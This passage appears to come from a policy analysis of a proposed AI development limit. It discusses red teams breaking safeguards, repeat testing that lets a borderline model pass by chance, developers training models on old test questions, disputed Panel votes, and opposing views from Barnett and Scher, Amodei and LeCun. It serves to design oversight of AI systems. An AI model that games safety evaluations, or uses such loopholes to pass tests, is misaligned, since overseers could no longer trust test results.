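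Suppose one red team breaks the safeguards on its second day. The limit stays in place, and the developer repairs the weakness and applies again three months later. The inspectors need new material because the developer could otherwise train its model to handle the old questions. Repeated applications also give a model more chances to pass by luck. A model right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000 trials, so over ten attempts its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. The 90-day wait slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

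In a disputed result, one of 30,000 answers might contain technical information that two Panel members consider seriously dangerous, while two others think it is in any good textbook and the fifth abstains. If the answer counts as a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 in 10,000 and the model fails the test. Neither side has three votes, so the limit stays, and the developer has to wait and take a new test. Under the opposite default, the developer could start training on day 61 with the same evidence. Disputes like this would be fairly common, because even a model ten times safer than required would produce at least one failure in about a quarter of such tests.

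People who want a long halt would find the clause much too easy to satisfy. Barnett and Scher want development to stop until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think might take decades. They would probably object that the tests examine how today's models behave, whereas they fear far more capable models that nobody understands. They might add a requirement to explain how a model works, or remove the right to apply again every 90 days. Those who think people should never build AI beyond a certain level would delete the clause.

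Amodei would probably reverse the default, as his proposed waiting period does. Others who worry about foreign competition might let the limit rise whenever a developer outside the agreement came close to it, regardless of the test results.

Yann LeCun, who opposes limits on research, prefers to regulate products. That would move the tests from training to release, leaving developers free to build and use models internally. Even milder rules face plenty of resistance. Amodei's proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

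A government with its own AI programme might agree to every test in the clause and ask only that military models be exempt. The other signatories would then have to decide whether to accept a limit that applied to companies but not to the states enforcing it.
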